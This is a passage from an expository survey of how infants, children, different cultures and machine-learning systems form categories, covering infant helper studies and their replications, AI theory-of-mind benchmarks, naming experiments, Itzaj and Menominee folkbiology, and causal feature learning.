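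Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to reproduce a related finding, in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. If three in four infants really preferred helpers, 16 or fewer out of 32 would reach for the helper in only about one study in 500.

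Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment using the same plan, fixed in advance, and the analysis included 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. A correction (2025) clarified one of the statistical analyses without changing any conclusion.

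A preference for helpers in the hill experiment is therefore either absent at this age or much weaker than the original study suggested. Some narrower findings still stand for now. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference at 11 months. It measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and used a ball scenario that may produce larger effects. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, found that infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in line with how well they understood the goal of the agent in need.

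The replication tested whether infants favour helpers, not whether they see the climber as an agent with a goal. Infants could understand the climber's goal and still not care who helped. But the experiments on goals and hidden agents also used small groups, often of 20 infants or fewer in each condition, as the original hill experiment did. Their results are more consistent than those of the helper studies, but few have been tested on the scale of the replication.

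### Machines on the infants' tests

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments into a test for computer programs. The program watches eight short animations of simple shapes, then a ninth in which a shape acts either plausibly or implausibly. The program's prediction error serves as a measure of surprise, like an infant's looking time, and should be larger for the implausible version. Each plausible ending is paired with an implausible one, so guessing scores 50%.

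The benchmark has five sets of tasks. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists what a program must expect:

- agents move efficiently, unless they have shown otherwise
- an agent prefers the object it has sought before
- a different agent may prefer a different object
- agents go for a goal they can reach over one they can't
- agents take the steps needed to reach a goal, such as removing an obstacle.

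In 2021 neural networks did no better than guessing on tasks about which object an agent prefers. They had learned to predict movement but had not connected it to what the agent wanted. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the same tasks to 11-month-olds and to neural networks in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023). The infants expected agents to act towards objects rather than locations, and to act efficiently. According to the Association of American Universities, the networks showed no such understanding of what motivated the actions.

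*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark* instead describes a program that represents each agent as having preferences and some degree of efficiency. It infers both from the agent's behaviour, much as the models in the previous section infer what bags of marbles have in common. The program was nearly perfect on most of the tasks. So a prepared concept of an agent is enough to pass them, but the program's designers supplied that concept. A neural network that Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas Bulling published in 2024 outperformed earlier ones on three of the five tasks, and was better at linking preferences to particular agents. The early failures therefore don't rule out that networks can learn these expectations.

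Researchers have mostly tested newer models on other tasks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used two tests from psychology on nine leading models that process both images and text. One test shows animated triangles that drift at random, act towards simple goals, or interact as if one were coaxing or tricking the other. A scoring guide is used to rate how much intention a viewer's description attributes to the triangles.

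The models' scores were close to those of typical adults for the first two kinds of animation. For the third, they attributed too little intention. Their average was more than three times closer to that of a group of autistic adults than to that of typical adults, though Zhang and colleagues stress that this describes the scores and is not a diagnosis. The other test requires the viewer to ignore objects that another person can't see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models failed to ignore them on 78% of trials, a mistake children often make. Reasoning helped several models considerably. No model was closest to typical adults on both tests.

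Weak visual perception may account for some of these errors, since a model that can't follow how two triangles move will describe their intentions badly even if it understands intentions well. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models on basic visual skills that don't involve agents. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

### What a machine would need

If learning the category of agent requires preparation, more video will not reliably teach it to a machine, and designers will have to build some of the preparation in. Brenden Lake, who worked on the infant benchmark, argues in a statement quoted by HealthExec that machines meant to think as flexibly as adults should draw on the core abilities that infants have. The preparation might be quite general. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein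 and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learned a range of physical concepts from video, but its success depended critically on representing scenes as separate objects. For agents, designers might similarly supply a way to represent things that have goals, and the machine could learn which things those are.

If learners can form the category of agents without inborn preparation, a machine with enough experience of people and animals should form it by learning to predict them. An inborn bias like the chicks' would be an intermediate case. Engineers could imitate it by choosing what the machine watches, and to some extent they already do, because people tend to film other people.

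A machine told "don't hurt anyone" would protect a wind-up toy and ignore a sleeping person if it took "anyone" to mean "things that move by themselves". Copying the infant's category would not solve this problem. Twelve-month-olds follow the "gaze" of a furry object that beeps at them, and a machine that matched them exactly would do the same. To use the word "person" as adults do, it would have to learn which agents adults count as people, and that may vary between cultures.

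## The view that categories are learned from other people's words

A child can learn which agents count as people partly by listening to what adults call people. Adults use the word for newborns and strangers but not for dolls and wind-up toys, so the child does not have to find the boundary alone. On the view that categories are learned from words, people learn much of how they sort the world this way. Few people have seen the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, but many know from doctors, or from people repeating what doctors said, that cases of the disease belong together.

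A model trained on human text could learn categories in the same way, without seeing or touching anything. Words can't be the only source of categories, since 30-month-olds who heard no new name still matched the blocks that started the machine. But words may add a great deal to what children find for themselves.

### One name for several things

In 1995 Waxman and Markow gave infants of 12 and 13 months four toys from one category, such as four animals, one at a time. Some infants heard the same made-up name for every toy, while others heard only "See here?" The experimenter then offered a new animal together with something else, such as a fruit. Infants who had noticed that the first toys were all animals should have found the fruit more interesting. Those who had heard the name preferred the fruit, and the others showed no reliable preference.

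Waxman and Braun (2005), in *Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories*, tested whether names help infants form a category only when every object gets the same name. They studied 54 infants of about the same age. Infants who heard one name for all four toys gave 64% of their attention to the toy from the new category, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 56% for infants who heard a different name for each toy and 57% for those who heard none. Of the 18 infants in the first group, 16 preferred the new category, compared with 12 and 10 in the other two groups. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the evidence for the preference itself, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

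The help seems to come from words, not from sound in general. In an earlier experiment that Waxman and Braun describe, tones matched to the naming phrase in loudness and length had no such effect. Names also help only with broad categories. Twelve-month-olds group horses together without a name, but a name helps them with a category as varied as "animal".

Names also affect what infants remember. Northwestern University's *Naming guides how 12-month-old infants encode and remember objects* (2020) reports that infants who hear one name for several objects mainly encode what the objects share, while infants who hear a different name for each object encode what makes each one different.

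A calculation shows why a repeated name is informative. Take again the table of 10 steel objects, 10 brass ones, 20 stones and 20 sponges. Someone picks two objects at random from the things she calls "blickets", and they turn out to be a steel one and a brass one. Suppose the learner began with four equally likely meanings: steel things, metal things, hard things and everything on the table. "Steel things" is now impossible. The chance of picking that particular pair in that order is:

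- 1/20 × 1/19 = 1/380 if the word means metal things
- 1/40 × 1/39 = 1/1,560 if it means hard things
- 1/60 × 1/59 = 1/3,540 if it means everything.

This makes "metal things" 74% likely. If she then picks a second steel object, the probability rises to 87%. The learner has reached the right category without testing anything on the machine. But the learner already had to be considering "metal things" as a possible meaning, so the name helped select a category and did not create one.

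### Different names, different things

If one name suggests one kind, two names should suggest two kinds. When a ball comes out from behind a screen and goes back, and then a toy duck does the same, adults conclude that there are two objects behind the screen. Twelve-month-olds do too, but ten-month-olds have trouble unless they already understand words such as "ball".

Xu (1998), in *The Role of Labeling in Acquiring Kind Concepts in Infancy*, tested whether naming the objects would help 24 nine-month-old infants. Some infants heard a voice say "a ball" or "a duck" each time the object appeared, while others heard "a toy" for both objects. When the screen came down, infants who had heard two names looked longer at a single object (8.6 seconds) than at two (7.3 seconds), as if one were missing. Infants who had heard "a toy" looked longer at two objects (7.8 seconds against 5.4), as infants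 do when they have seen nothing come out. The direct comparison between the two groups did not reach the usual standard of significance, so the result is suggestive.

Xu proposed that children may have a built-in expectation that nouns for objects name kinds. If so, learning from words depends partly on that expectation. In a later commentary, *Language and conceptual development*, Xu (2002) calls words "essence placeholders", meaning that a word can mark a kind before the child knows what its members share, such as the magnets inside the blickets.

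### When the name and the looks conflict

In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) gave children questions where an object's name suggested one answer and its appearance suggested another. In one item, four-year-olds saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin than the tropical fish. The experimenter called the shark a "fish". She said that the tropical fish stayed underwater to breathe and the dolphin came up for air, then asked how the shark breathed. Other items used squirrels, gold and pearls. The later studies used variations on the same task, and some of the children in them were five.

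| Task | Answers that followed the category |
|---|---|
| The name and the looks pointed different ways | 68% |
| The same, with clearer instructions | 73% |
| The name and the looks agreed | 88% |
| The child heard no facts about the other two pictures | 53% |
| Related names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", replaced a single shared name | 63% |
| The child chose which colour of dot to put on the picture | 57% |
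| The facts depended on size or shape, such as weight | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%. Adults given similar problems with harder facts followed the category 86% of the time, so the four-year-olds were already a good part of the way from guessing to the adult rate.

The third row of the table used the same pictures as the first, but the shark was now called a "dolphin". Children who heard this name said 88% of the time that the third picture was like its lookalike, compared with 32% when the names linked it to the other picture. The new name changed their answers even though it was wrong. A child or machine that trusts names will therefore learn the speaker's mistakes along with the speaker's knowledge.

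These results might be explained without any idea of kinds. If young children generalise by similarity, as Sloutsky and colleagues concluded, a shared word may be just one more thing that two pictures have in common, like a shared colour. Two rows of the table count against this. Children still followed the category when the names differed, although only 6 points more often than when they chose dots, where the category was irrelevant. And if a shared word simply made two things more alike, it should do so whatever the question, but it had no overall effect on answers about weight. The average there was 49%, but 4 of the 20 children consistently followed the name, apparently thinking that it settles even how much something weighs. Another 4 consistently followed the looks, and the other 12 did neither.

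Names affect what children test as well as what they conclude. Schulz, Standing and Bonawitz, in *Word, thought, and deed*, gave 32 preschoolers five magnetic blocks called "blickets", which stuck to a board. The experimenter then poured out ten identical-looking blocks with no magnets. She called these "blickets" for half of the children and "dax" for the other half, and left each child to play. Of the 16 children who heard "dax", 8 tried only one of the new blocks on the board. All 16 who heard "blickets" tried more than one. Both groups played for about the same time.

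A shared name led children to expect a shared causal power, and they kept investigating when the first block failed. But the name "dax" led half of the other group to stop investigating after one failure. If one of the remaining daxes had been magnetic, those children would have missed it.

### General statements and lessons

Adults also tell children what a kind is like. By the age of two, children can talk about a whole kind, in sentences such as "Dogs have four legs". Unlike "All dogs have four legs", this sentence stays true if one dog loses a leg. It means that having four legs goes with being a dog, and a listener can reasonably suppose that something about dogs explains it. One sentence can convey what a child would otherwise have to learn by seeing many dogs, including which exceptions to ignore.

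The same feature makes general statements risky. Suppose a child hears that the people across the river are bad at sums. The reason may be that their school burned down, but the sentence leaves that out. Because it has the same form as the one about dogs, the child may look for a cause inside the people. A machine trained on millions of such sentences could make the same mistake, since the frequency of a claim doesn't show whether a mechanism underlies the category or people are only repeating what they have heard.

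The way an adult demonstrates something can partly take the place of a general statement. By age three, children who see an adult deliberately show what an object does may take this as a lesson about the whole kind, even if the adult has mentioned the kind's name only in passing beforehand. Two-year-olds do not yet do this when the name is mentioned only in passing. Text rarely records how somebody held up an object or whether they were looking at the child, so a learner from text must use other clues that a lesson applies to the whole kind, such as whether the passage comes from a textbook.

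### Learning about things one has not seen

In the experiments described so far, the child could see or handle the objects while an adult named them. A machine trained only on text cannot do either, so the closest comparison is with children who learn from talk about absent things. Northwestern University's *By 15 months, infants begin to learn new words for objects* (2025) describes such a test. Infants heard a new word, such as "kumquat", in a context that suggested a fruit, while the picture of the kumquat was hidden. They then saw two unfamiliar objects, a kumquat and a whisk, and were asked where the kumquat was. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer at the fruit, but 12-month-olds did not.

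These infants had worked out from speech alone what sort of thing the word "kumquat" named, but they had already seen other fruit. They could relate the kumquat to things they knew, while a machine with no experience of fruit could relate it only to other words.

People blind from birth are in a similar position with colour. They can learn from others that ripe tomatoes and fire engines are both red, and then group them correctly. They can also infer a colour nobody has mentioned, for example that an animal that lives on snow and hides from its prey is probably white. Unlike the machine, they know the objects through touch and hearing. Their knowledge is therefore good evidence that words can make up for one missing sense, but much weaker evidence that words can make up for all of them.

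A text learner's accuracy will also depend on what people choose to write. Suppose 95 of every 100 sheep are white and 5 are black, and writers mention the colour of 1 in 100 white sheep but half of the black ones. On average, writers would then mention 0.95 white sheep and 2.5 black ones per 100 sheep, so 72% of the mentions would be of black sheep. A learner who treated the mentions as a representative sample would conclude that most sheep are black. Taking into account why people mention colours could correct the error, but the learner would need other evidence about what writers leave out.

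By this reasoning, text should be a good source for features that people discuss, such as what a thing is for, what it belongs to and what it causes. It should be a poorer source for features that everyone present can see, or that people know only from handling things, such as how firmly to hold an egg. Many current models also learn from images, which should help more with visible features than with those learned by handling.

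### Categories that nobody labelled

Text could also supply categories through patterns in how people use words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed this process in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that learns by predicting the next word. They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "flee". Both kinds can come before "to the", but the nouns that follow tend to differ. The fully trained model predicts nouns like "family" after verbs of giving and nouns like "airport" after verbs of motion.

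They measured how far the model's predictions after two verbs differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the average of the two sets of predictions and asks how far each set lies from it:

D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose only two nouns are possible. If the model gives "family" a probability of 0.9 after "give" and 0.1 after "go", D is 0.53 bits. If it gives "family" a probability of 0.9 after "give" and 0.8 after "sell", D is only 0.014 bits. When D is larger between the groups of verbs than within them, the model's predictions divide the verbs into two classes.

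The researchers calculated this at many points in training. The giving and motion verbs separated into classes about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from one another. For another pair of classes, the two changes began together. A simpler learner that only counted which words appeared near each verb learned the peculiarities of individual verbs before the classes were clear. So the model seems to have learned something general before the details, much like the simulated learner that learned a theory of causation before most of the particular systems.

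The model did not need a sentence in its training text stating that some verbs take a recipient and others a destination. It found a grouping that somewhat resembles the difference between those who can receive things and places one can go, but this is far from understanding what a recipient is. The experiment covered only verb categories in one small model, whose training did not resemble a child's. It shows that a text learner can form human-like classes from word use alone, but leaves open whether classes like "poison" arise the same way.

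### Passing on categories and finding new ones

Gopnik and Nazzi point out that names let people quickly learn the causal powers of things from others and pass on their own discoveries. Gopnik and others have since argued that language models transmit what people have found out on a large scale but do not discover new causal structure themselves, whereas a child does when she works out which blocks start a machine.

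One reason to doubt this view is that the model had to find the verb classes itself. But the classes were already present in how people write, so a defender of the view can call this a subtle form of transmission. A better reply is that texts can together imply conclusions that nobody has drawn. One person may write that a workshop paints all its blocks red, and another that the same workshop puts magnets in most of its blocks. Someone who reads both can work out why red blocks usually start the box, which is a small discovery if nobody had connected the two facts before.

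The reader could do this because the two texts happened to describe the causes. If every text said only that red blocks usually work and blue ones usually don't, no number of texts could settle whether the paint was responsible, but one report of an intervention could. The report might describe somebody painting a blue block red and the block staying silent. If that result has a probability of 0.1 when paint matters and 0.9 when it doesn't, a reader who began undecided should now be 90% confident that the paint is irrelevant. A second, independent report of the same result raises this to about 99%. A hundred copies of the first report add nothing, although a learner that counts sentences may treat them as a hundred observations.

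The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the existing texts contain. If people have already done the relevant interventions, a machine that combines their reports well could find causal categories that no person has named. Otherwise a new test is necessary, as it would be for a person who only reads. A model that can run experiments avoids this limit, but it is then learning from the world as well as from words.

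If a machine did find a new category, there would also be no human word for it, and people could miss the discovery until somebody connected it to things they already name. Existing words can cause trouble too, because people use the same word for different things. A botanist counts a banana as a berry, for example, but a cook probably does not. A learner trained on the writing of both learns two categories with the same name, and has to work out from context which one a speaker means.

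## The view that categories depend on culture and purpose

A cook and a botanist disagree about whether a banana is a berry because they want to know different things about it. On the view that categories depend on culture and purpose, much of how people sort things varies in this way with how they live or what they want.

Plants and animals are a hard test for this view. Every society has to deal with them, and many species differ so plainly that we might expect everyone to group them the same way. Researchers can also compare each society's groups with biologists' classification.

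### Levels that recur across societies

The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that people everywhere sort living things into the same few levels. For example, a swamp white oak is a kind of white oak, which is a kind of oak, which is a kind of tree, which is a plant. Berlin thought the oak level was the most important. Its groups usually have one-word names and often match a scientific species or genus. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) quotes him calling these groups "beacons on the landscape of biological reality".

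*Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) compares evolutionary taxonomy with the classifications of Maya groups, the Menominee of Wisconsin and other Americans. The correlation between the folk and evolutionary classifications averaged 0.75 for groups at the level of oak, and about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Usefulness does not explain these groups, since the Itzaj Maya of the Guatemalan rainforest classify many plants they never use, and group the horse with the tapir, a wild animal they eat. According to *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998), people also sort by use, for example into edible and inedible, but these special-purpose groupings exist alongside a general one.

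In the 1970s, by contrast, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that the most natural level for students at Berkeley was "tree" or "fish", rather than "oak" or "trout". This may be because they knew little about nature. In a later survey at Northwestern University, fewer than half of the students had heard of the alder or the buckeye, both common near the campus.

Coley and colleagues tested what people expect of a category rather than what they know about it. They told Northwestern students, for instance, that all trout have a certain enzyme and asked how likely it was that all fish have it. They asked the Itzaj similar questions about diseases. In both groups, confidence fell sharply when the conclusion moved from the level of oak or trout to the level of tree or fish. The students expected oaks to have a lot in common, although they could say little about them.

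Coley and colleagues suspect that the students got this expectation from names, since a listener can tell from the name "red oak" that it is a kind of oak, while the Itzaj could also rely on experience. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, point out that the pattern also appears where names give no such clue, as with dog, poodle and toy poodle. If names are even partly responsible, a machine trained on text could favour the same level as people without knowing much about living things.

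### Sorting the mammals of two regions

Atran describes a 1997 study he published with Alejandro López, John Coley, Douglas Medin and Edward Smith. Twelve Itzaj and twelve students from rural Michigan each sorted name cards for the mammals of their own region into piles, then merged the piles into larger ones and split them into smaller ones. The sooner a person put two animals together, the closer the researchers took them to be.

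The two groups agreed substantially with each other and with evolutionary taxonomy. They also differed from the taxonomy in some of the same ways. Both put cats with dogs, although dogs are more closely related to raccoons, apparently because they gave weight to size and ferocity. Both put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, even though it is the only marsupial in either region.

Other groups were particular to the Itzaj, who put monkeys, squirrels, raccoons and kinkajous together as animals that live in trees. The researchers checked this group by asking which plants matter most to the forest and which animals have most to do with each plant, and the answers linked the same animals. The Itzaj also put the fox with the cats because they gave more weight to its size and hunting habits than to its snout, paws and way of mating, which they knew were like a dog's. They counted bats as birds.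 The students had learned that bats are mammals but put them next to rats, although bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats.

These results depended on how the researchers asked the question. In early trials they asked the Itzaj which animals were most alike, and the answers conflicted. For example, some people put horses with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, and some put tapirs with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals. The shared taxonomy appeared only when the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", wording they adopted after hearing the Itzaj call the horse and the tapir companions by nature. American students sorted the animals the same way whichever question they heard.

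The Itzaj had a classification much like the students', but they did not use it first when asked about likeness. Researchers might have concluded that the two groups see animals quite differently if they had asked only the first question, and would have missed how readily the Itzaj sort by use if they had asked only the second.

### Different reasoning from similar categories

The two groups also used their categories differently. Suppose that horses and donkeys share one unfamiliar property, and that horses and gophers share another. Which property is more likely to belong to all mammals? American students tend to choose the second. The similarity-coverage model, a standard account of such judgements, explains this by asking how close each member of the category is to the nearest animal in the pair. As a small example, take horses, donkeys and cows as one group of mammals and gophers, mice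 and squirrels as another. Let each animal's similarity be 1 to itself, 0.8 to others in its group and 0.2 to the rest. The average for each pair is:

- horse and donkey: (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.57
- horse and gopher: (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.87

The Itzaj did not favour the more varied pair, and in some tests they chose it less often than chance. They thought about how a disease would spread between the animals. One Itzaj woman reasoned that a disease found in both tapirs and squirrels had probably needed a bat to carry it, whereas rats and pocket mice live closely enough to share one without help. Atran reports that the Itzaj did value varied evidence in other settings, such as when deciding whether to sample one forest plot or several.

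This difference may not be cultural, because the Itzaj also know far more about animals than the students do. To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked Americans who work with trees similar questions. According to Medin and Atran, parks maintenance workers chose the more varied pair less often than chance, like the Itzaj. Landscapers and taxonomists chose it more often than chance, though less often than undergraduates. The maintenance workers had grown up in the same country as the students, so practical knowledge is probably part of the explanation. But taxonomists also know a lot about trees, so what people use their knowledge for seems to matter too.

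### Experts and good examples

Medin and Atran describe another study in which American novices, American birdwatchers and the Itzaj sorted pictures of 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from Guatemala. The table gives the correlation between each group's sorting and scientific taxonomy.

| | Chicago-area birds | Guatemalan birds |
|---|---|---|
| American novices | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| American birdwatchers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
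| Itzaj | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The Itzaj sorted the birds of Chicago more like scientists than American novices did, although the Itzaj did not know these birds or Western science. This is good evidence for the view that categories come from the world. It also suggests that people have to learn what to look at before they can find those categories. Even the highest correlation with the scientific classification, 0.70, accounts for only about half of the variation (0.70² = 0.49).

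Purpose has a clearer effect on which members people consider the best examples. Students' ratings of trees mostly followed how common the trees' names are, while tree experts preferred tall trees without undesirable features. For the Itzaj, the truest mammals are the jaguar, the mountain lion and the tapir, all striking animals that matter to the life of the forest. The Itzaj say that a forest where nobody hears the jaguar is no longer a true forest.

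People with similar expertise can still categorize differently. In rural Wisconsin, Menominee fishermen sorted fish by ecology much more often than fishing experts from the neighbouring majority culture, and this held across a broad range of expertise. They also rated the sturgeon, which some Menominee consider sacred, as a better example of a fish than the majority-culture experts did. The two groups live side by side and both know fish well, so the difference probably comes from what each community teaches and values.

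### Whether people are animals

Susan Carey found in the 1980s that young American children treat people as the model for other living things. When they learned that people have an unfamiliar substance inside them, they readily concluded that dogs have it too, but they were less willing to reason from dogs to people. Four-year-olds even reasoned more confidently from people to bugs than from bees to bugs. Carey concluded that children's ideas about biology grow out of their understanding of people.

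Medin and Atran report a similar test with four groups of children. The results for urban children in Boston roughly matched Carey's. Rural majority-culture children in Wisconsin reasoned from one species to its near relatives, but they were reluctant to reason from animals to people and often explained that "people are not animals". Menominee children on the nearby reservation showed no reliable difference between reasoning from people to animals and from animals to people, and even the youngest often reasoned about ecology. Their community's origin story has people descending from a bear, and their clans are named after animals. Yukatek Maya children of four and five in Mexico generalized no more readily from people than from other animals.

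Carey's pattern may therefore come from knowing little about any animal except people. Kindergarten children who had raised goldfish, for example, were more likely than others to reason about a frog by comparing it with a goldfish. But lack of knowledge does not explain why rural children in neighbouring communities disagree about people. Atran claims that no society untouched by Aristotle's ideas puts people and animals in one category. The Menominee children's answers are compatible with this claim, because the children could expect people and bears to have the same substance inside and still treat them as different kinds of being.

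### Groups of people

Children in many places think an animal's kind depends on its birth parents. Medin and Atran describe an experiment in which Yukatek Maya children and adults heard about a baby animal raised by another species, such as a calf raised by pigs. At every age, participants mostly expected the baby to grow up like its birth parent, both in familiar traits, such as mooing, and in traits they could not have known about, such as the shape of its heart during sleep. Children in the United States and Brazil gave similar answers.

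It is less clear that children think this way about groups of people. In a 2001 study by Maurice Bloch, Gregg Solomon and Susan Carey, 7- to 10-year-olds in a remote Zafimaniry village in Madagascar tended to say that an adopted child would take after the adoptive parents. Medin and Atran doubt that this refutes a universal belief in inborn natures, because Zafimaniry adoption usually involves relatives and is not permanent, and because the story used in the study gave one set of parents much more negative traits than the other. They suggest testing children in a society whose adults do not think of ethnicity as inborn. If those children still thought of it as inborn, that belief would seem to come first and the adults' view later.

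Social categories probably vary more across cultures than animal categories do. A calf raised by pigs is a cow wherever it lives, but whether an adopted baby belongs to its new family's clan or caste depends on that society's rules, which can change. Atran notes that many societies name their clans after species, which makes the clans more memorable, somewhat like natural groups. But members of such a clan usually have to marry outside it, whereas members of a species breed with one another. People can borrow the idea of a natural kind for a group whose boundaries they set themselves, so an outsider who knew only the clans' names could badly misjudge how membership works.

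### Billions of sketches

The largest recent comparison, *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2.6 billion sketches from 236 countries and territories. The sketches came from QuickDraw, an online game covering 344 concepts, in which a player has 20 seconds to draw a given thing, such as a fish, while a neural network tries to recognise it.

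The researchers grouped the sketches of each concept by appearance and found a median of two forms per concept. Nearly everyone drew a donut the same way. Pizzas were either whole or a slice, and phones included landlines and several kinds of smartphone. But fish also split into two forms, because some faced left and others right, so different forms do not always reflect different ideas of the concept.

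Pera and colleagues then used neural networks to rank the concepts by how alike their drawings were, and again by how alike their words were. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.098. For example, the nearest concept to a slice of pizza in the drawings was a triangle. This shows that things can look alike without being alike in meaning. Few people would dispute that, so the low correlation is weak evidence that people who draw and people who talk have different concepts.

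The more relevant comparison is between countries. For each form of a concept, the researchers calculated how much more often people in one country drew it than people elsewhere. If 600 of 1,000 pizzas drawn in one country are slices, compared with 4,000 of 10,000 elsewhere, the odds ratio is (600/400) × (6,000/4,000) = 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. They treated countries with similar ratios across many concepts as similar. The resulting map matched a map of countries' values and beliefs, based on the World Values Survey, 32% more closely than a map based on words did.

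Some of that gap may come from the way the researchers measured words. They translated each concept into a country's main language, so Australia and the United States automatically had the same similarity to Italy. The data are also limited because people in the United States made 41.3% of the sketches, and the set contains only drawings that the network recognised, which may have removed some of the most unusual ones.

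Pera and colleagues conclude that models trained on words alone miss much of how people's concepts vary, and that training on images may be necessary. The results show that people in different regions think of different examples when they hear the same word, but not that they disagree about which things the word covers. Someone who draws a landline would presumably still agree that a smartphone is a phone. Because the game supplied the list of concepts, it could not reveal a category that one culture has and another lacks.

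### One category or several

These findings may mean that people share one structure and differ only in its details, or that they have different structures that happen to overlap. The bird study used the cultural consensus model, which helps to distinguish these possibilities. The model assumes that everyone shares one classification and uses the pattern of agreement between people to estimate how well each person knows it. Two people who score 0.8 and 0.7 should then have an agreement of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If people from the same community agree more than the model predicts, they share something that is not in the common classification.

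With the birds, the researchers found a strong consensus across all three groups of participants. For the Chicago birds, members of each group also agreed with one another more than the consensus predicted. So for living things, the evidence favours a shared structure with local additions. These additions are large for categories broader than a species and for the inferences people draw from categories. No comparable evidence settles the question for categories of people, but societies make the rules for clans and castes, so the structure of these categories is more likely to differ between societies.

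A machine trained on many cultures at once could go wrong by averaging them. Suppose the Itzaj rate the fox's likeness to a cat at 0.8 and to a dog at 0.3, and the students rate them the other way round. If the machine learns equally from both groups, it rates each likeness at 0.55, which matches neither group's view. If 95% of its data comes from the students, it rates the cat at 0.325 and the dog at 0.775, and the Itzaj category has almost disappeared.

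Alternatively, the machine could keep the categories separate, like the two meanings of "berry". It could then group the fox with dogs for someone interested in ancestry and with cats for an Itzaj hunter. The human category for "oak" would be roughly a single category, while "best example of a fish" and "member of the clan" would each be a set of categories.

It could do this only for communities whose categories appear in its data. Most of the Itzaj who sorted the mammals could barely read or write, and only older adults still spoke the language. A machine trained on text would learn what they think about foxes mainly from anthropologists' writing.

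## What algorithms that discover causal variables can recover

A machine that learned about foxes and forests from cameras and other instruments, instead of from people's writing, would have to find its own variables in millions of unlabelled measurements. Researchers have built algorithms for this, and have proved that under certain conditions only the right variables fit the data.

### Grouping states by their effects

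Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, proposed a way to build a causal variable out of raw measurements. They call it causal feature learning. Someone first chooses an effect, such as a machine lighting up. Two raw states then belong together if producing either of them by intervention gives the same probability of the effect:

P(effect | do(state 1)) = P(effect | do(state 2))

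Suppose an experimenter covers blocks with copper, steel, felt or varnish and puts them on a machine that lights up with probability 0.9 for copper and steel, and 0.1 for felt and varnish. There are 15 ways to sort four surfaces into groups, and the rule picks the one that puts copper with steel and felt with varnish. The result is a variable with two unlabeled values, much like "metal" and "not metal". The grouping depends on the chosen effect, as *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) makes explicit. If the effect were sticking to a refrigerator, copper would be grouped with felt and varnish.

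Watching blocks that someone else has covered can give different groups. Suppose a metal surface lights the machine with probability 0.8, felt and varnish never light it on their own, and a magnet inside the block adds 0.2 whatever the surface. The maker produces equal numbers of the four kinds but puts magnets in some kinds more often than in others.

| Surface | Blocks with a magnet | Probability of lighting when we watch | Probability when we choose the surface |
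|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 80% | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Steel | 20% | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Felt | 80% | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Varnish | 20% | 0.04 | 0.1 |

In the last column, we assume that the blocks we cover are picked at random and that half of them hold a magnet. Watching suggests four groups, but the difference between copper and steel comes entirely from the maker's habits.

Watching still reduces the number of experiments needed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt proved that the groups found by watching almost always fit inside the causal groups, so a learner may have to merge some of them but will not have to split any. If 1,000 surface textures fell into the four groups in the table, an experimenter would need to test only one texture from each group, repeating each test enough times to estimate a probability. Exceptions occur when an exact coincidence hides a difference. For example, two surfaces with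 different effects might light the machine equally often if the magnets happened to offset the difference.

The researchers tested the method on small black-and-white images in which a horizontal line made a simulated behaviour more likely, while a vertical line had no effect but tended to appear with a hidden cause of the behaviour. A neural network learned from passive data and one experiment per group of images, then tried to alter images to switch the visual cause on or off. It failed almost 40% of the time. After 20 rounds of altering images and learning from the true effects, it failed 6% of the time and had learned to leave the vertical line alone.

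### Finding El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the eastern Pacific that returns every three to seven years and affects weather around the world. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) tested whether an algorithm could find it without knowing when it had occurred. The study used 13,140 maps of wind near the equator and the matching maps of sea temperature, from 1979 to 2014. Each map was a weekly average with 495 values.

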